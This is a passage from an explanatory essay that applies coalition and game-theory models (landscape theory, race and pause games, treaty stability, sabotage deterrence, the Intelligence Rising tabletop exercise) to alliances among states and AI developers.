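| Chinese developer alone | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Each state with the other's developer | 3 | 15 |
| States against developers | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| US developer alone | 5 | 5 |

The single camp now has the lowest energy, and the parties can reach it in two moves. China first joins the US and its developer, which lowers the energy from 3.5 to 1.5. The Chinese developer is then alone, so it joins them too, lowering the energy to 0. No other party would gain by moving first, because the US would be leaving its own developer and either developer would be leaving its own government.

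A smaller change in the US–China relationship may not be enough to bring the parties into a single camp. If the threat only ended the two countries' hostility, leaving their propensity at 0, the national blocs would still be lowest, at −2.5. The single camp becomes lowest when the propensity rises above about 0.42, but China does not gain by moving on its own until the propensity passes 0.67. Between those two values, the parties stay in the national blocs even though the single camp is lower.

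The single camp is also slow to break up. As the threat fades, no party gains by leaving on its own until the propensity between the US and China falls below 0. At a propensity of 0.2, for example, there can therefore be either two blocs or a single camp, depending on how the crisis has gone so far. The single camp is less secure if parties can leave together, because China and its developer would both gain by leaving as a pair once the propensity fell below a third.

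Some quarrels between allies do not shift alliances. In the rivalry case, the propensity between the US and its developer could fall from +1 to about −0.17 before the developer gained by joining the Chinese bloc, because the developer would still have a larger conflict with China. *Fragmentation versus Stability in Bimodal Coalitions* (Galam, 1996) gives a similar example from history, in which Germany recognized Croatia against the wishes of France and Britain, but its place in the European Community was never in doubt.

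### The test on Europe before the Second World War

Axelrod and Bennett tested the theory on 17 European countries, using data from 1936. These were the five major powers and the twelve countries that had a defense or neutrality pact with one of them. They measured each country's size with an index of population, industry and military strength.

The propensity score for each pair of countries combined five equally weighted factors. A pair lost a point each for a recent ethnic conflict, a border dispute and a recent war between them. It gained a point if the two governments were of the same type (democratic, fascist or communist) and lost one if they were not. Similarity of religion raised or lowered the score according to each population's mix of faiths.

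Of the 65,536 possible divisions, the one with the lowest energy placed 15 of the 17 countries on the side they later took. The model wrongly placed Poland and Portugal with Germany. With data from 1939, only Portugal was wrong. Just 154 of the divisions have two errors or fewer, so a random guess would do this well about once in 425 tries. But anyone who knew European politics in 1936 would also have beaten a random guess.

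The 1936 landscape had other valleys. *Coupled Ising models and interdependent discrete choices under social influence* (2011) describes one in which all the other countries united against the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Greece. That valley later disappeared, so the anti-Soviet alliance, stable in 1936, was no longer possible in the model. Axelrod and Bennett also applied the theory to computer companies that formed rival alliances over the Unix operating system in the 1980s.

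Galam's main criticism is that a correct result only confirms that the researcher chose suitable propensities. He showed that for any alignment, some set of propensities gives it the lowest energy. In the worked case, someone who expected governments to fall out with their developers could easily produce that result by entering −1 for each government and its developer and +1 for the US and China. The two states would then be allied against the two developers, with an energy of −11.5.

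In the European test, Axelrod and Bennett calculated the propensities from public data by a fixed rule, which limits the freedom to choose them. But they knew how the war had turned out when they chose the factors, the countries and the number of camps. Calbert (2009), in *An approach to modelling and inference based on Axelrod's Ising model*, used the theory for the Australian defense department and called the modeling of propensities "more of an art than a science". His version needed a number for the animosity between each pair of major religions, which he described as highly speculative. Florian and Galam, in *Optimizing Conflicts in the Formation of Strategic Alliances*, call measuring propensities a major challenge.

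A second dispute, over the theory's use of physics, matters less. Galam (1998), in *Comment on "A Landscape Theory of Aggregation"*, argued that the European model contains no frustration in the physicists' sense, since it has clear lowest points. Axelrod and Bennett replied in the same journal, and Kułakowski sides with them. The worked case supports their view because it has a single lowest division but still contains two tense triangles, which is what Vaccario and colleagues mean by frustration.

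In *On Alliance Prediction by Energy Minimization, Neutrality and Separation of Players*, Hatamian tested whether the restriction to two camps had steered the model toward the right answer. He reproduced the original results and then added a neutral camp. Portugal moved into it, and every other country stayed where it was. When he instead made propensities weaken with distance, Portugal joined the Allies. This suggests that the result does not depend on having exactly two camps. However, it is not a fresh test, because Hatamian used the same war and the same data. His model also placed neutral Switzerland with the Allies.

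Galam proposed a different explanation of why alliances shift. In his model, countries have their own friendships and quarrels, and they also gain from belonging to a large bloc. During the Cold War these gains were so large that local quarrels had no effect. When the Warsaw Pact dissolved, the quarrels in Eastern Europe mattered again. *Spontaneous coalition forming* finds that without such blocs, countries change partners all the time. By this account, an alliance can break up because its members no longer gain much from the bloc, even if their feelings about each other haven't changed.

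### Looking one move ahead, or several

Real alliances do not have to divide the world into camps, since a country can be allied with two others that have no pact with each other. Matthew Jackson and Stephen Nei modeled this in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2015), where each pair of countries is either allied or not. In their model, a country is vulnerable if an attacker and the attacker's allies are together stronger than the country and those of its own allies that do not join the attack.

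Suppose three states have strengths of 3, 2 and 2. The two weaker states form an alliance, and their combined strength of 4 deters the strongest. But the strongest can offer one of them an alliance and a share of the spoils. If that state accepts, the third loses its only ally and faces a combined strength of 5 with its own 2.

Jackson and Nei proved that if alliances serve only military purposes, no network of them is both peaceful and stable. Trade can make a peaceful network stable. Suppose a strong state offers either of two weaker allies a share of the spoils for helping to attack the other. If both weaker states earn more from trading with each other than they could get from the spoils, neither will accept. An AI developer that depends on an ally's chip factories has the same kind of reason to stay loyal.

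To support the model, Jackson and Nei show that wars between states became much rarer after 1950, while trade and alliances grew. The timing fits the model, but nuclear weapons arrived in the same period, and the decline may have started earlier. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, counts about one war between great powers per decade over five centuries, but only three in the twentieth century.

Both landscape theory and Jackson and Nei's model assume that the parties are myopic, so they judge each move by its immediate result. A farsighted party also considers how others will respond. In the worked case, suppose the threat raises the propensity between the US and China to 0.5. China's frustration in the national blocs is then 0.5. If it joins the US, its frustration rises to 1, because it has left its developer behind. A myopic China therefore stays, but a farsighted China joins the US because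 it foresees that its developer will follow, which would bring its frustration down to 0.

Foresight can also stop a party from switching allies. In the earlier example of a three-way deal worth 85, a farsighted L would have refused R's offer of 51 and kept the 50 from its pact with G, because if L accepted, G would then make R an offer that left L with nothing.

To look ahead in this way, a party has to know what the others want. If China is wrong about what its developer wants, it ends up worse off than if it had never moved.

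### Promises when power is about to shift

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon described how foresight can also ruin an agreement that would benefit both sides. Two states may both prefer a deal to a war, but if one is growing stronger, it cannot credibly promise to keep the deal later. This commitment problem can arise even if neither side is mistaken about the other's strength.

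Suppose State A and State B are disputing something worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. If they fight now, State A has a 70% chance of winning everything. Each side loses 10 by fighting, so State A can expect 60 from a war and State B 20. A peaceful split of 65 for State A and 35 for State B would be better for both.

Now suppose State B is about to catch up, and in a year State A's chance of winning will be only 30%. By then 90 of the total will be left. State B could expect 63 − 10 = 53 from a war, but the deal would give it only 35, so it would break the deal or demand a new one. To avoid a war then, State A could keep at most 90 − 53 = 37. Even with the full 10 for the first year, it would have only 47, which is less than the 60 it can expect by fighting now, so it attacks.

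Whether a deal is possible depends on the size of the shift. If State A's chance of winning fell only to 50%, it could get up to 65 by waiting, so a deal would be possible.

Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several explanations of war that had seemed separate. One of these explanations concerns disputes over sources of power. If State B gives up some of its AI chips to settle a dispute, it will be weaker in the next one and may have to give up more. It may therefore refuse a concession that it could easily make if the dispute were about money.

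Advanced AI could shift power faster than any arms program. Suppose State A is close to building a system that would put it far ahead, and promises to share the benefits with State B afterwards. State B has little reason to trust the promise, because State A will no longer need its goodwill once it has the system. Allies have the same problem. A developer may offer its government a permanent veto over new systems, but the government has little reason to rely on the offer if the next system will make the developer too powerful to punish.

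A promise is easier to believe if the stronger party delivers part of it in advance and cannot take that part back. Slowing the shift also helps, because each side then has to trust the other with less at once.

### When enemies become allies

In the worked case, a shared threat is enough to bring two rival states together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, argues in *The Coalition* (2025) that history supports this. It lists seven alliances that included rivals or enemies and says that such coalitions last only as long as the threat. The aftermath of those alliances was more varied than this suggests.

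| Alliance | Earlier relations | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Athens and Sparta against Persia, 481–479 BC | Rivals for leadership of Greece | They were fighting each other within 25 years |
| Venice and Spain against the Ottomans, 1571–1573 | Rivals in the Mediterranean | Venice made a separate peace in 1573 |
| Britain and France against Russia, 1854–1856 | Enemies until 1815 | They did not resume their old wars |
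| Russia and Japan in the First World War | At war in 1904–1905 | Russia made a separate peace in 1918, and Japan sent troops to Siberia |
| Britain, the US and the Soviet Union against Germany, 1941–1945 | Ideological enemies | The Cold War began within a few years |
| Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan, from 1936 | At war for a decade | They clashed in 1941, and full civil war resumed in 1946 |
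| The US and Iran against ISIS, from 2014 | Long-standing enemies | The US killed a senior Iranian general in 2020 |

Three of the alliances (Athens and Sparta, the Allies of 1945, and the US and Iran) fit MIRI's rule fairly well, because the partners turned on each other after their common enemy had lost. But three others failed while the enemy was still dangerous. Venice left the Holy League two years after the alliance's naval victory at Lepanto, Russia left the First World War after a revolution, and Chinese Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army while Japan occupied much of China.

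The list also includes only alliances that formed, so it can't be used to measure how often a shared threat fails to unite enemies. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all had reason to fear Germany in 1939 and negotiated that summer, but in August the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany instead. It joined Britain's side only after Germany invaded it in June 1941. Axelrod and Bennett's model places the Soviet Union against Germany, which is correct for the period after the invasion but not for the nearly two years before it.

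An AI system would be a less obvious enemy than an invading army. MIRI concedes that the threat is not yet clear and does not come from a hostile state. Some governments and companies would also see the system as a source of wealth and power, even if others saw it as a threat. MIRI considers a future plausible in which either the US or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other only has doubts.

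## When would rival developers and states agree to slow down, and would the agreement last?

Even if two rivals fear the same AI system, each has to decide whether to hold back while the other may be racing. The best-known early model of this decision is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1, once, and its score is its capability minus its caution. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and its caution is the probability that it avoids a disaster. Suppose one of two teams leads by 0.3 in capability, and both regard losing as no better than a disaster. If the leader chose a caution of 0.5, the other team could win with any caution below 0.2. The leader therefore lowers its caution to 0.3, where its rival cannot overtake it even with no caution, and the chance of disaster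 is 70%. With a smaller lead, the leader would have to be even less cautious to stay ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) that knowing too much about a rival's progress adds to the danger in this model.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether two rivals face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how the danger of a race compares with the prize for winning it. In a report for RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out the point at which one game becomes the other.

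State A and State B are both developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace people in most or all economic and military tasks. Each can either keep to a normal pace or accelerate and give less attention to risk. In this example, first place is worth 100 and second place 20. At equal speeds each state has a 50% chance of coming first, but a state that accelerates alone has a 75% chance. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both states' payoffs by the same amount.

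| | Danger costs each state 10 | Danger costs each state 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for that state, 30 for the other | 50 for that state, 10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

Accelerating alone raises a state's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, and first place is worth 80 more than second, so the expected gain is 20. If the danger reduces its expected payoff by less than 20, accelerating is always better and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the reduction is larger, a state that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too.

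In both columns, though, a state that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too. This follows from the assumption that one reckless state creates all the danger, so holding back while the other races makes nobody safer. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two reckless states were more dangerous than one. In the right-hand column, a state facing a racing rival would do better to hold back if the added danger from its own acceleration lowered its payoff by more than 20.

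In a repeated version of the game, the states choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Both can then agree to hold back until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Suppose the danger counts as a loss of 10, and each round without AGI brings a state 3 if both hold back, 2 if both accelerate and 4 if it accelerates alone. The agreement then holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below 50%. Above that, the threat of punishment is too weak, because there may be no later round in which to carry it out. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI still seems far off. But a state's speed in this model affects only who reaches AGI first and how dangerous the result is, not when AGI arrives, so the model is of little use for understanding a slowdown in the ordinary sense.

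In Roussel and colleagues' model, the two states can be unequal. Each chooses between pausing and racing toward superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If a catastrophe would be harmful enough, both pause. If the harm would be too small, both race, most often when they are closely matched. Between these extremes, there are cases where each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. In other cases, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees the leader's pause as its only chance to win. A joint pause becomes easier when coming second is less harmful and when neither state is sure that superintelligence can be built.

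### Two developers who can watch each other

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026. That month, the economists Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which models when companies would slow down without government intervention. In the model, two developers see each other's progress and can change speed at any moment.

Each developer picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety, which stands for alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced developer's capability is at or below the level of safety. Once it is above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both developers' profits. The developers count only their own lost profits,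 not the harm to anyone else.

A developer's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If α = 0.6 and β = 0.4 a year, each developer's profits grow at a rate of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a year when both race. When both pace, meaning they keep capability level with safety, profits grow at g times that rate, which is 0.1 if g = 0.5. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.1 to the growth rate, but it risks disaster. In the simplest case this risk, called the hazard, is the same however far ahead of safety the developers are. Mutual pacing is then at least as good for both as mutual racing if the hazard is 0.1 or more, which is roughly a 10% chance of disaster a year.

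If the hazard is 0.2 and future profits are discounted at 0.5 a year, pacing is worth 1/(0.5 − 0.1) = 2.5 times a developer's current yearly profit, while racing is worth 1/(0.5 − 0.2 + 0.2) = 2.0 times.

Developers may race even when pacing would be better for both. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each developer gets 2.5 if both pace and 2.0 if both race. If neither could ever see what the other was doing, one that raced while its rival paced would get 3.33, leaving the rival with 1.25. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both would race. Pacing can hold in the model because a developer sees at once when its rival breaks away, and starts racing too. The one that broke away then gets 2.0 instead of 2.5. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when capabilities are visible and the developers start level, permanent pacing is an equilibrium exactly when it is at least as good for both as racing.

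Racing can be an equilibrium at the same time. The paper compares a racing strategy with a pacing strategy and finds three regions:

| Hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.1 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.1 to 0.3 | Both |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.3 | Only pacing |

If its rival will race regardless, a leader that slows from full speed to the speed of safety loses 0.3 a year in growth, so slowing is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 0.3, the upper cutoff. When both slow down, each loses 0.3 through its own restraint but gets 0.2 back through its rival's, for a net loss of only 0.1. Between the cutoffs, what each developer does depends on what it expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt.

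Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.12, so the developers could sustain pacing even when the danger was much lower.

An agreement can also come too late. Developers already ahead of safety must stop and wait for safety to catch up, and they remain exposed to disaster while they wait. At a hazard of 0.2, two evenly matched developers prefer waiting to racing only if safety will catch up within about 11 months.

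A developer that is behind races until it draws level, so the leader can get an agreement to slow down only by waiting and giving up its lead. Once they are level, the laggard has a reason to stop because going further would set off a race, so the leader can risk waiting.

### What secrecy and verification change

Companies often have better systems in their laboratories than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay before anyone else sees a developer's progress. A developer can then race in secret. By the time its rival responds, the developer has a lead that the rival cannot close, because both are now racing at full speed.

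In the example, pacing is worth 2.5, while secret racing is worth 2.35 if the delay is one year and 2.60 if it is two years. Pacing therefore fails if the delay is longer than about 19 months. With a hazard of 0.12, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, it fails if the delay is longer than about three months.

Knowing a rival's progress helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas it did harm in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team in the older model chooses only once, so it can use the information only to decide how cautious to be. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a team can also use it to respond to cheating. They conclude that companies can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track it from inside the company.

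Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask the same question about two states that have already signed an agreement. They set the value of keeping it at 1. A state that secretly breaks it sets off a race and expects to get

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × cheat's chance of winning.

If keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5 and the race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, cheating is the better choice only if the cheat's chance of winning is above 74%. Verification lowers that chance. If the other side notices quickly, the cheat has little more than an even chance of winning, and cheating is worth about 0.68. If a secret project can run long enough to raise the chance to 90%, cheating is worth 1.22. Inspectors therefore need to catch cheating before it produces a large lead, but they don't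 need to make it impossible.

The limit is sensitive to the value of winning and the chance of catastrophe. If winning is worth 2, a 56% chance of success is enough to make cheating worthwhile. If winning is worth 1.5 but the chance of catastrophe is above a third, cheating is not worthwhile even for a state certain to beat its rival. Aarne and Petrie also treat losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, which makes agreements look somewhat safer than they are. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit would fall from 74% to 68%.

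One proposal is to fit AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove what the chip has been used for. Some versions only report violations, and others block them. With chips that only report, every state still has a large stock of unrestricted computing power, so if the agreement collapsed, the race that followed would be extremely fast. Chips that block violations avoid this, but a state that found a way around the block could race while its rivals' chips were still locked. That would raise its chance of winning and make cheating more tempting. Inspecting chips at the factory reduces that risk. If inspectors examined one chip in a thousand at random, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 tampered chips.

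A state that is far ahead may not sign. If it has an 80% chance of winning and the other numbers are unchanged, racing is worth 1.08 to it, so its rival would have to offer concessions that made the agreement worth more than that.

### Threats of sabotage

Rivals that do not trust each other might still restrain each other by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If a state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first with covert tampering and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centers. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states attack before a rival's project succeeds rather than in retaliation for an attack.

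The RAND payoffs can be used to work out how credible a threat of sabotage must be to deter a state. When the danger is set at a loss of 10, a state gets 70 by accelerating alone and 60 if neither state accelerates. If sabotage would leave it with 30, it will hold back when it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above 25%.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses about as much by halting its program as by having it sabotaged. It therefore risks little by continuing, and would be tempted to do so unless sabotage were certain. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a determined state. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its rivals could escalate. Rivals could also aim their threats at the riskiest methods, such as letting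 AI systems design their successors without human involvement, so that even a state that kept racing might choose a safer route.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that developers could restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and that even the Stuxnet computer worm probably hit only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage only delays a project, deterring a state that hopes for world dominance would require threatening other things it values, which would raise the risk of war.

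Researchers also disagree about whether rivals could tell when to act. AI research is being automated gradually, so there may be no obvious moment when a project crosses the line. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

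*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a standoff is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's project. These conditions may not last. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. A state that expected this would have a reason to strike early, just as a declining state may prefer a war now to a worse bargain later. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves see sabotage as a temporary arrangement that would push states toward agreed verification.

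### Why treaties with many members tend to be small

Much of the theory of agreements among many states comes from work on environmental treaties. No higher authority can force states to keep a treaty, so economists ask which treaties would be self-enforcing. A treaty is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. In the standard model, the members choose the emissions that are best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, recount that the first such models, in the early 1990s, typically produced treaties with two or three members. With the formulas economists use most often, a stable treaty has at most four members, however many countries there are.

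Their own example has four countries, and pollution harms all of them except country 4. The table gives each country's payoff under some of the possible treaties.

| Members | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.57 | 6.07 | 1.57 | 4.50 | 23.71 |
| 1 and 2 | 11.78 | 6.28 | 2.56 | 4.50 | 25.12 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 12.41 | 6.91 | 2.41 | 4.50 | 26.24 |
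| 1, 2 and 4 | 12.67 | 7.17 | 3.33 | 3.61 | 26.78 |
| All four | 13.41 | 7.91 | 3.41 | 3.08 | 27.81 |

When countries 1 and 2 sign, each gains 0.21, but country 3 gains 0.99 without doing anything. If country 3 joined, it would get 2.41 instead of 2.56, so it stays out. A treaty among all four produces the most in total, but country 4 would leave to get 4.50, and then one of the others would leave too. The only stable treaties are between two of the harmed countries, and these achieve about a third of the possible gain.

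Transfers can hold together a treaty among countries 1, 2 and 4, but not one among all four countries. To stay in the three-country treaty, each member must get at least what it would have if it left and the other two carried on: 12.09 for country 1, 6.59 for country 2 and 4.50 for country 4. These minimums add up to 23.19, and the three members produce 23.44, so they can pay country 4 to stay. In a treaty of all four, the minimums add up to 29.00 and the members produce only 27.81, so no set of payments is enough.

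The demands are this high because each country expects the others to keep the treaty going if it leaves. If every member believed that the treaty would collapse when anyone left, the four would demand only 23.71 in total, and 27.81 would be more than enough. But, as with the pact between L and G, the threat of collapse is hard to believe.

Grabisch and colleagues study a penalty for leaving a treaty, which could be a payment or a loss of reputation. In their model, countries join or leave one at a time, and those that gain most are the most likely to move. A penalty of at least 1.424 makes the four-country treaty stable, because it cancels what country 4 would gain by leaving. However, the countries reach this treaty only if country 4 starts the process, which happens in about 19% of cases. If another country starts, a pair forms and nobody else joins, because the penalty gives outsiders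 no reason to join. Farsighted countries would have country 4 start, because under the paper's rule for dividing the gains, the other three end up better off and country 4 no worse off.

If trade penalties made every country outside the treaty lose 1.5, country 3 would rather join countries 1 and 2 than stay out, and so would country 4. All four would then sign in whatever order they were asked, as long as the members were willing to bear the cost of restricting trade. Treaties also commonly require a minimum number of signatures before they take effect, so that the first countries to sign don't make sacrifices alone.

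The comparison with AI is limited because every cut in pollution helps a little, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model the danger depends only on the most advanced developer. A pause without the leader would not reduce that danger, so the leader cannot benefit from the others' restraint as country 3 does, but it is tempted to try to win. Countries far from the frontier are more like country 3, because they would benefit from a pause even if they left others to pay for inspections and to lose trade by enforcing it.

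### Could middle powers restrain the leaders?

Two AI safety organizations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have proposed that middle powers, which have substantial economies but no leading AI developers, form a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Members would restrict AI hardware and software exports to outsiders and AI service imports from them. If an outsider's research became more dangerous, members would impose sanctions and finally cut it off economically altogether. In extreme cases, they would claim a right of self-defense.

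The design uses several devices from environmental treaties. The agreement would take effect only when its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, so that no small group had to confront a superpower alone. The trade restrictions would make staying out costlier as the coalition grew. Members would also impose each penalty together, which would spread any retaliation among them.

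Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, considers the proposal honest about what it would take to restrain the superpowers, but thinks governments would never accept it. The proposal gives members no way to back out, and any that defected would gain a lot. A member that made chip equipment, for example, could sell to the superpower that its partners were boycotting. Leicht also expects any US government to reject limits imposed from abroad, and argues that middle powers have no resources to spare for a global mission that conflicts with their national interests.

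A penalty large enough to deter a superpower may also be hard to impose. In the four-country example, a loss of 1.5 was enough because country 4 gained only 1.424 by staying out. A superpower that expected superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance would have far more to gain. Conjecture and ControlAI accept that once superpowers believe they are close to superintelligence, even complete economic isolation may not stop them. The coalition would therefore have to form early, when fewer governments are convinced of the danger. An article in Persuasion also argues for acting soon, because today's projects are large enough to monitor, but better algorithms and chips could make them too small to find within a few years.

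*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that puts the US and China at the head of the coalition. They would be the first members of its governing council and would verify each other's compliance independently. Other countries with significant power over AI development could join the council later. This plan includes the two countries whose absence would ruin the agreement, but it requires them to agree first, a step the middle-power proposal tries to avoid.

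Middle powers also have other uses for their money and influence. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) favors national strategies for developing and using AI, and Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) recommends partnerships among countries with complementary strengths. The better these alternatives look to a government, the more a coalition has to offer it. The research group Forethought advises middle powers to build bargaining strength through chip factories and robots, or by keeping nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. It also mentions putting American data centers where other countries could easily attack them, to make it harder for the US to go back on a deal.

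## What alliances form when people play the governments and companies?

The models of races and treaties allow each party only a few moves. Players of *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise about a race to advanced AI, can try anything they can describe, including bribing a rival's engineers, nationalizing a company or signing a treaty they are already breaking. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge started the game as a free-form role-play in 2017 and gave it fixed rules in 2019.

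### How Intelligence Rising works

A game usually has four teams of two or three people. Two teams play the US and Chinese governments, and two play companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Larger groups can add another company. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). No team plays an AI system, whereas someone does in the AI Futures Project's exercises.

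The teams move up a technology tree, a chart of which advances in AI depend on which others. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Each team has a budget and research capacity, which combines its scientists, data and computing power. It also has scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military strength) and cyber power (the ability to hack others and resist being hacked).

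Each turn represents two years and begins with negotiation among the teams. Each team then commits to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research capacity among projects. A team may keep its policy actions or its research plan secret. Once every team has committed, the facilitator settles the results using dice, personal judgment and the teams' scores.

The turn below is invented, but its moves resemble examples given by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. During the negotiations, Alphabet has promised the US government that it will help set up a safety institute and spend the next two years mainly on safety research.

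| Team | Policy actions | Research |
|---|---|---|
| US | Founds the institute; gives more visas to AI researchers | Safety |
| Alphabet | Joins the institute; opens a research hub in Europe | More capable systems (secret) |
| China | Builds chip factories; hacks Alphabet to copy its research (secret) | Safety |
| Tencent | Pays for university scholarships; helps China hack Alphabet (secret) | More capable systems |

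The facilitator announces that the institute now exists and that the visas, factories, scholarships and research hub have added to the teams' research capacity. In private, the facilitator compares the cyber power of China and Tencent with Alphabet's and rolls the dice. If the attack succeeds, China and Tencent get Alphabet's research and learn that Alphabet has broken its promise to the US government, which still doesn't know.

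Players get only two policy actions a turn, so using one to help an ally leaves one for everything else. Tencent used one to join the attack, and the US used one on an institute that its partner was not taking seriously.

If the teams agree on a treaty to slow down, the facilitator may add a defection check, in which each party secretly says whether it will comply or try to cheat. The more effort the parties have put into verification, the harder it is to cheat. At the end of the game, each team that deploys a top-level system rolls to determine whether the system is safe, and one unsafe system is enough for the story to end badly.

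### Where the findings come from

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Three facilitators each listed the patterns they had noticed. They then grouped these patterns in a session led by the paper's fourth author, who had not run any of the games.

The paper acknowledges the weaknesses of this method. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' moves, and wrote the paper. They also exchanged lessons throughout, so their observations are not independent. Record forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games, so the paper gives hardly any counts and mostly describes how common a pattern was with phrases such as "quite a few games".

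The players also differed from typical officials and executives. At least 39 of the 43 groups included people who worked in AI or AI governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. Of the games played in person, 21 were in the UK, seven in the US and none in China. Most players came from the US and Europe, and many were visibly less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones.

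### Blocs along national lines

The teams usually divided into an American bloc and a Chinese one. The players of China and Tencent in effect acted as one party. They spent most turns planning together at the same table, although the facilitators had presented them as separate teams and had not told them to cooperate.

The choice of teams makes national blocs likely, since each company's obvious partner is its own government. But the rules allow the four teams to divide in any of 15 ways, including an alliance between the two companies. The national blocs in the worked case for landscape theory came from invented propensities. Here the propensities come from the players, so the unity of the Chinese teams may largely reflect what Western players believe about China.

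The designers also tried adding other parties in the early free-form games. They found that parties that neither did advanced AI research nor had direct authority over it had few moves and rarely affected the outcome, and the later versions have no such teams. Players of those versions therefore cannot form a coalition of middle powers like the one Conjecture and ControlAI propose.

The American bloc was looser. US government players spent the early turns persuading the companies to join them, and often had to offer something in return, such as favorable regulation. In quite a few games, US companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. They also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

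The election rule may explain part of that difference. Every second turn, the facilitator rolls dice to decide who wins the US presidency, taking into account factors such as unemployment and foreign interference. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new government often broke with earlier policies and agreements. This gives American companies a reason to doubt their government's promises that does not apply to Chinese companies, whose government faces no elections. Secrecy does not explain the difference, because all the teams can act in secret.

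The companies also spent a fair amount of time trying to convince both governments that AI safety mattered, and Chinese government players raised the subject with American companies. These contacts do not appear to have led to lasting alliances, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues list none among the recurring patterns in their preprint. They describe companies as stressing safety to governments while often giving it a low priority internally.

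### Partnerships and nationalization

Midway through a game, teams tended to set up joint bodies. Some were industry groups for safety research, and others were partnerships between the US government and a company to build more capable systems. Late in the game, the Chinese government often nationalized its company, while the US government was more likely to form a partnership or take a majority stake. In these American partnerships, the company often kept the final say over whether to deploy a top-level system, and the government provided military protection.

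Much of this follows from the rules and how the facilitators applied them. Companies have an advantage in research, so a government that wants to compete directly usually has to take one over. When a US team tried to nationalize a company, the facilitator required an extra check, such as a roll for opposition in Congress or a contest of soft power to represent the company's lawsuits. The finding that nationalization is harder in the US is therefore partly an assumption. That assumption may be sound, but the facilitators did not all handle nationalization the same way.

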